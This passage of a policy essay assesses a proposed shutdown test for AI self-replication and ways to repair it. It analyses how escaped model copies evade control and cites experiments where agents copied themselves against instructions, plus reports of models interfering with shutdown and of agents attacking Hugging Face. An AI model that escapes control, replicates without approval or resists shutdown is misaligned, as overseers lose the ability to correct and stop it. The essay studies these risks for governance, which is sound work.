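Most of these benefits don't depend on publishing the most dangerous models. A cassava detector, for example, is unlikely to need an emergency shutdown. The conflict is sharpest for a model like GLM-5.3, which is useful to both ordinary programmers and people who break into banks. Whether or not a replication ban should cover open release, a developer could at least run such a model as a hosted service for some months before publishing it. If a serious fault came to light in that period, the developer could still halt the copies. The drawback is that users would have to wait for a model they could own, and competitors might publish theirs without a similar delay.

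### How long would it take to remove Chinese models?

In November 2026, the chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, warned that American companies were coming to depend on Chinese open-weight models. They compared this with carriers' reliance on network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee had warned about the two companies in 2012, but carriers kept buying from them, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace the equipment.

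Accounts differ on how long it would take to remove Chinese models. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reported that the chairmen who wrote the foreword to the House Homeland Security Committee's joint report said removal would take several years and cost taxpayers billions once the models were established. In the foreword, the chairmen use "years" and "billions of dollars" for earlier foreign technology, but they write that replacing AI models "can take months of work". They also consider derivatives far harder to trace than equipment, because a company can rename a model and build it into a product without disclosing its origin.

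The months are needed to replace the model, not to halt it. Airbnb could presumably stop its Qwen copies in minutes, but it would then have to customise and test another model before that model could answer 80,000 messages a day. A company that had already prepared a substitute could switch much faster. A company that didn't know it was using Qwen, because a supplier had put it inside another product, might not start replacing it.

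The chairmen's recommendations include an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. The list would help companies that want to comply find copies they didn't know they had. It would also help a government work out whom to call in an emergency, but it would not cover the anonymous user running a copy on eight chips in an office.

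## Does the power to stop every copy show that replication is acceptable?

The power to stop every copy does not by itself show that replication is acceptable. A developer might be able to halt everything in its own data centres within a minute while an escaped copy of the same model runs on a server abroad. Another developer might be unable to halt a copy that nobody has any reason to stop.

Nobody appears to have published a defense or criticism of the shutdown test. Some of the arguments for and against it come from writing on related proposals, and the rest follow from the definitions of its two versions.

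### The case for the test

The test permits ordinary scaling. A service that starts hundreds of copies a day passes as long as its developer can list and halt them, and nobody has to approve each one.

The shutdown test also doesn't require knowing what an AI system intended, which is hard to determine even in a laboratory, as *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) shows. In its overload test, which was like the one described earlier, agents had to keep a service's response times below 50 milliseconds. Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen-2.5-72B both copied themselves in all ten of their trials. Claude started 20 copies in total and never exceeded what the task required, while Qwen started 66 and exceeded it every time.

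Zhang and colleagues treat excess copying as the sign of risk. They could measure the excess because they had designed the task and knew how many copies it required. In a real service, nobody knows exactly how many copies are needed, and a cautious engineer might add a few spares. A regulator using the shutdown test doesn't have to decide whether those spares were a precaution or a sign of risk.

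A regulator can also watch a drill and see whether the copies stop. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a former researcher at a leading AI company calls red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". The remark concerned limits on AI systems that do AI research, but it fits the shutdown test well, because developers have less room to dispute a rule that takes little judgment to apply.

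The best argument that it does is that a developer can correct a mistake about copies if it can still halt them. Barnett warns that governments may recognise a dangerous threshold only after crossing it, and recommends that they act early to keep their options open. Representative Nathaniel Moran makes a similar case for the AI Kill Switch Act in the announcement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, saying that AI should keep advancing but humans must remain able to control it.

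Barnett and Moran argue that people should keep the power to stop AI systems. That would make the power necessary for acceptable copying. The shutdown test also treats it as sufficient, and this causes most of the test's problems.

### Five cases

In the table, the developer is assumed to keep accurate records and to be able to halt anything on its own machines before the deadline. The hospital uses a small model to read scans on a computer with no outside connection, and has no agreement with the developer about stopping the model. The last column gives a judgment that most people would probably share.

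| Case | Custody version | Universal version | Reasonable verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's software adds copies as demand rises | Pass | Pass | Acceptable |
| An AI system starts unapproved copies inside the developer's cluster | Pass | Pass | Needs investigation |
| A copy escapes to an outside server | Pass | Fail | Unacceptable |
| The developer publishes the weights and strangers run them | Pass | Fail | Depends on the model |
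| A hospital runs a harmless copy offline | Pass | Fail | Acceptable |

All five cases pass the custody version, so it cannot distinguish the escaped copy from ordinary scaling. The escaped copy fails the universal version, but so does the hospital case. The unapproved copies pass both versions.

### How an escaped copy drops out of the custody version

The custody version of the test covers only the copies that the developer controls. Suppose a developer controls 6,000 running copies and can list and halt them all. The model then sends its weights to an outside server and starts another copy there. Now 6,001 copies are running, but the developer still passes because it can list and halt the 6,000 it controls. It would also pass if a thousand copies had escaped.

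An escape can even turn a failure into a pass, although it makes the situation much worse. For example, the model might start a copy on a forgotten machine in the developer's building. The developer controls that machine but doesn't know about the copy, so the developer fails the test. If the copy then moves to a server abroad and leaves nothing running behind it, there is no longer an unlisted copy on any machine the developer controls, so the developer passes.

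A broad reading of "control" might prevent this. The developer would usually have some legal claim, perhaps under trade-secret law, against a person who ran its weights without permission, so an escaped copy arguably stays within its legal control. But a legal claim is of little use against an unknown operator, or against a system that nobody is operating. The broad reading would also be a strange way to read SB 1047, given its supporters' assurances to open-source developers.

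People worry most about copies that nobody controls. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that use AI agents, describes a "shadow population" of agents that an organisation believes it has shut down. These agents keep using resources and acting in ways that others can trace to the organisation, but nobody oversees them and no single party can force them to shut down. The framework places this danger at the edge of what rules for organisations deploying agents can address.

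*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that shutting down servers would no longer stop an AI system once it could replicate reliably. It also argues that copies better at avoiding detection or earning money would then displace the others, much as in natural selection. This requires the copies to differ, but exact copies of the same weights differ only in their instructions, memory and surroundings, so selection might be slow unless the system could also modify itself. Even without selection, a single capable copy in the wrong place could do serious damage.

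SB 1047 required other safeguards against escapes besides full shutdown. Under the California Legislature's enrolled text, a developer had to have reasonable cybersecurity protections before training began, appropriate to the model's risks and to attackers with significant resources. Before releasing the model, the developer had to take reasonable care that actions by the model or its derivatives could be traced to the one responsible. It also had to report dangerous escapes within 72 hours.

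These duties cover different stages of an escape, from preventing it to identifying the copy afterwards. A developer could have complied with the shutdown requirement and still broken the law through poor security. A replication test based only on the definition of full shutdown would omit these duties.

### What the universal version condemns

The universal version of the test covers every running copy in the world, so a developer that can't stop an escaped copy fails. But a developer also fails if it can't halt the hospital's scan reader, even though that model can't spread or attack anyone and the hospital can turn it off.

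The World Economic Forum group that wanted red lines to be measurable also wanted violations to be obviously unacceptable, meaning they cause severe harm and offend widely shared norms. The hospital's copy does neither. Even systems that can copy themselves and evade shutdown aren't always a serious threat. Barnett expects that some might spread widely while being far from able to cause large-scale harm.

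Open release almost automatically fails the test, since a developer can't recall downloaded copies. A law could exempt models that developers have already published, but for new ones, requiring the power to stop every copy amounts to a ban on open weights, however small or useful the model. It also makes the developer answerable for what strangers who download the model do.

A regulator would also have trouble enforcing this rule. Inspectors would need access to private computers to confirm that no unlisted copy was running anywhere. Some of the researchers in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* thought that enforcing red lines on AI research would probably require unjustifiable, authoritarian levels of control or surveillance. The objection is stronger here, because a rule about AI research could focus on laboratories, while this one would have to cover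 computers in places like a hospital basement.

### Unapproved copying that passes both versions

A system can copy itself against instructions without causing a failure under either version of the test, as long as the copies stay where the developer can see and stop them. In a variation of their experiment that comes close to this case, Zhang and colleagues told the agents not to consume any of the cluster's resources, then put the service under load as before.

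| Model | Trials with new copies, standard instructions | Trials with new copies, resources forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| o4-mini | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The copies were in a managed cluster, where an administrator could presumably have listed and deleted them with a few commands. All four models would therefore have passed both versions of the shutdown test.

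Claude Sonnet 4 made no more copies than the task needed, so it counted as safe on the researchers' measure of excess copying, but it would have been the worst of the four under a rule requiring permission. It is harder to say whether its behaviour was alarming, because the instructions conflicted. The agents also had to keep the service fast, which they could hardly do without using more resources, and an employee given the same orders might have broken one of them too. A developer would still want to know that its model had resolved the conflict by copying itself, and the shutdown test gives the developer no reason to check.

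SB 1047 might not have required the developer to report this either. The bill counted a model's autonomous behaviour as a safety incident only if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, and two extra copies on the developer's own machines would rarely do that.

### Harm that comes before the stop

A copy can do serious damage while its developer is still able to shut it down. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on OpenAI's machines, and OpenAI could have stopped them at any time if it had understood what they were doing. In an August interview posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026), Lieu cited such attacks as a reason to pass his bill quickly, pointing out that the models hacking other companies were advanced "closed-weight" models, whose developers had never released the weights.

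The argument from reversibility is only partly right, because stopping a copy doesn't undo what it has already done. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent sells a client's investments faster than the client can read the confirmations.

Perez suggests a delay between an agent's instruction and its irreversible effect. A bank could hold a transfer before settling it, for example, or a company could keep deleted files recoverable for a time. The delay protects people only if

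delay > time to notice the problem + time to halt the action.

OpenAI's new procedure allows up to an hour to raise and investigate a serious alert, so a one-hour hold on payments would be slightly too short. Perez would delay only actions harmful enough to justify the inconvenience, with exceptions where waiting is dangerous.

Drills may also give too favourable a picture, because in experiments some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down.

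### Does the test reward giving up control?

If "control" means the practical ability to halt a copy, a developer can shrink its duties under the custody version by removing remote cutoffs from customers' copies, as explained earlier. Even very reliable cutoffs give it a reason to do so. If each of 1,000 cutoffs works 99.9 percent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all 1,000 copies stop is

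0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

A developer that keeps the cutoffs will therefore probably fail the test, but it would pass if it removed them. The rule is meant to keep AI systems under control, yet it would reward the developer for making a thousand of them harder to stop.

A defender of the test can answer that other rules would prevent the worst abuses. SB 1047 would have banned releasing unreasonably risky models, so a developer could not lawfully have escaped the shutdown duty by publishing dangerous weights. Moving copies into a separate company might not have helped either. Courts would have had to disregard the separation and hold affiliated companies jointly liable if the companies had arranged their structure to avoid liability unreasonably and this would have frustrated penalties or court orders. Developers also have commercial reasons to keep control, since customers who can run a model themselves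 may stop paying for access.

This answer is convincing for dangerous models and sham companies. It is less convincing for the thousand remote cutoffs, because a developer could cite ordinary technical reasons for leaving them out and nobody could easily disprove it. A regulator could remove the incentive to leave them out by counting every copy the developer supplied under contract, whether or not the developer kept a way to stop it. The developer might still decline to supply customers who refused the cutoffs.

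### Who holds the switch?

The universal version creates the opposite incentive, because a developer can pass only by keeping the ability to shut down every copy. Whoever controls the shutdown system can then cut off all of the developer's users. That might be the company's management, a government that pressures the company, or an intruder.

Kryś and colleagues describe decentralised AI, in which many people contribute the hardware, as a possible counterweight to the largest computing companies. They also note an argument that people and nations will lose economic and political power unless advanced AI is widely available, and not just through a few central providers. They take no position on whether decentralisation is good overall, and they acknowledge that a fully decentralised system would have no obvious point at which to intervene. This protects users from a central authority, but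 it also prevents an emergency stop.

One reply is that the law can limit when anyone uses the switch. Perez would require each emergency order to give reasons and conditions for resuming service, and to expire after a short period unless the authority showed again that the order was necessary. The people affected could seek prompt review. The U.S. House of Representatives draft of the AI Kill Switch Act provides for court review and would have the Secretary of Homeland Security report every order to Congress, but it sets no expiry date for orders. Anthropic objected to the June order against its models but accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

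This reply seems sufficient for the custody version. Developers can already switch off the copies on their own machines, and a legal duty to do it reliably adds little to their power. Rules about when the government may order a shutdown would even improve on the present situation, in which it has used export law to do so.

The universal version is harder to defend, because legal limits won't stop an intruder and may not stop a government that ignores its courts. The developer could require two independent organisations to approve a full shutdown, but that would slow the response to an emergency. Users would also have no alternative if every developer had to keep the same kind of switch, whereas today a company that distrusts every developer can download a model and run it itself.

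### Three possible repairs

Lawmakers could add a duty to prevent loss of control, restrict the universal version to dangerous models, or combine the shutdown test with human approval.

| Case | Custody version plus a duty to prevent loss of control | Universal version for dangerous models only | Custody version plus human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic scaling | Pass | Pass | Pass, with standing approval |
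| Unapproved copies in the cluster | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Escaped copy | Fail | Fail if dangerous | Fail |
| Open-weight release | Pass | Fail if dangerous | Pass, if the developer approved it |
| Harmless offline copy | Pass | Pass | Pass |

#### A duty to prevent loss of control

With this repair, the custody version would also require that no copy start running outside the developer's control unless the developer has authorised the transfer of the weights. An escaped or stolen copy would violate this requirement, but a lawful release would not, and neither would the hospital's copy if the hospital obtained the model legally.

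SB 1047 required reasonable protections, so a developer with excellent security might have lost its weights to a foreign intelligence service without breaking the law. That standard is fair for imposing fines but poor for deciding whether replication is acceptable, because the stolen copy is equally dangerous however careful the developer was. A sensible law could treat every escape as a failure of the test and penalise only careless developers.

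The duty can't bring back a copy that has left, and a developer can't prove that none has. It would also have no effect on unapproved copying inside the cluster. But it is a modest change with a clear precedent in SB 1047, and it corrects the custody version's worst flaw.

#### A universal rule for dangerous models

Restricting the universal version to sufficiently capable models would exempt the hospital and most open releases. Barnett's category of "catastrophically dangerous" models is one possible boundary. It includes any model that could cause catastrophic harm directly or substantially help to develop another model that could, as well as any model that someone could modify to do either.

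A regulator would need a way to tell which models these are. The computing power used in training is easy to measure, but a fixed threshold would soon miss some dangerous models. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, an equally capable one might take about 10²⁵ in two years at the slow rate, or 3 × 10²² at the fast rate.

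Tests of ability avoid that problem but are much less certain. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) examined 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025 in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They rated the evidence on autonomous replication "speculative" because the two relevant studies conflicted. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not how likely the danger is, and newer models may be far more capable. But they also found that none of the 19 studies gave strong grounds for predicting behaviour in real use. They think researchers may be unable to get such evidence responsibly for the most dangerous properties.

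A model's ability also doesn't fully determine how riskily it copies itself. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reports that larger models in the same family tended to copy themselves more riskily, but that some highly capable models stayed within safe limits while others of similar ability did not. A threshold based on ability alone would not distinguish the safe models from the unsafe ones.

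Even with a perfect threshold, the rule would be oddly indirect. Once strangers have a dangerous model's weights, nobody can shut down every copy, so a developer could comply only by never publishing the weights. A ban on publishing the weights of models above the threshold would be easier to understand and would have the same effect on open release. The universal shutdown rule is a useful addition only for copies that the developer supplies to customers and partners, where a shutdown clause or a cutoff can make a difference.

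#### Human approval as well as shutdown

The third repair uses the IDAIS statement's requirement of human approval. The statement's signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*. Adding that requirement to the custody version would catch the unapproved copies in the developer's cluster, which neither of the other repairs does. It would also catch the escaped copy, which nobody approved.

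IDAIS asks for human "assistance" as well as approval, which, read literally, rules out any scaling that software does alone. To allow such scaling, the law would have to accept standing approval, with limits on which model may run, where, and in how many copies. In the main experiment by Zhang and colleagues, permission for two extra copies would have covered everything Claude Sonnet 4 did, while Qwen-2.5-72B averaged between six and seven. The approval must also come from someone entitled to give it, because otherwise a thief could approve running a stolen copy.

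People are often bad at reviewing a machine's requests for approval. Perez describes research in which human overseers defer to a machine even when it is wrong, and lose concentration when they rarely have to act. He also cites Ben Green's study of 41 policies on human oversight, which concluded that the policies depend on a check people can't perform. A worker who clicked "approve" 260 times a day would provide little protection. It would be better for a person to set the limits occasionally and for software the model can't alter to enforce them.

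Of the three repairs, this one produces the most sensible results in the five cases. Most of the improvement comes from requiring approval, but the shutdown test is still useful because people may approve copies they cannot stop. The combination would still allow a developer to publish a dangerous model, since the developer would have approved the release and would not control the copies that followed. Preventing that requires a separate rule on release, such as the one in SB 1047.
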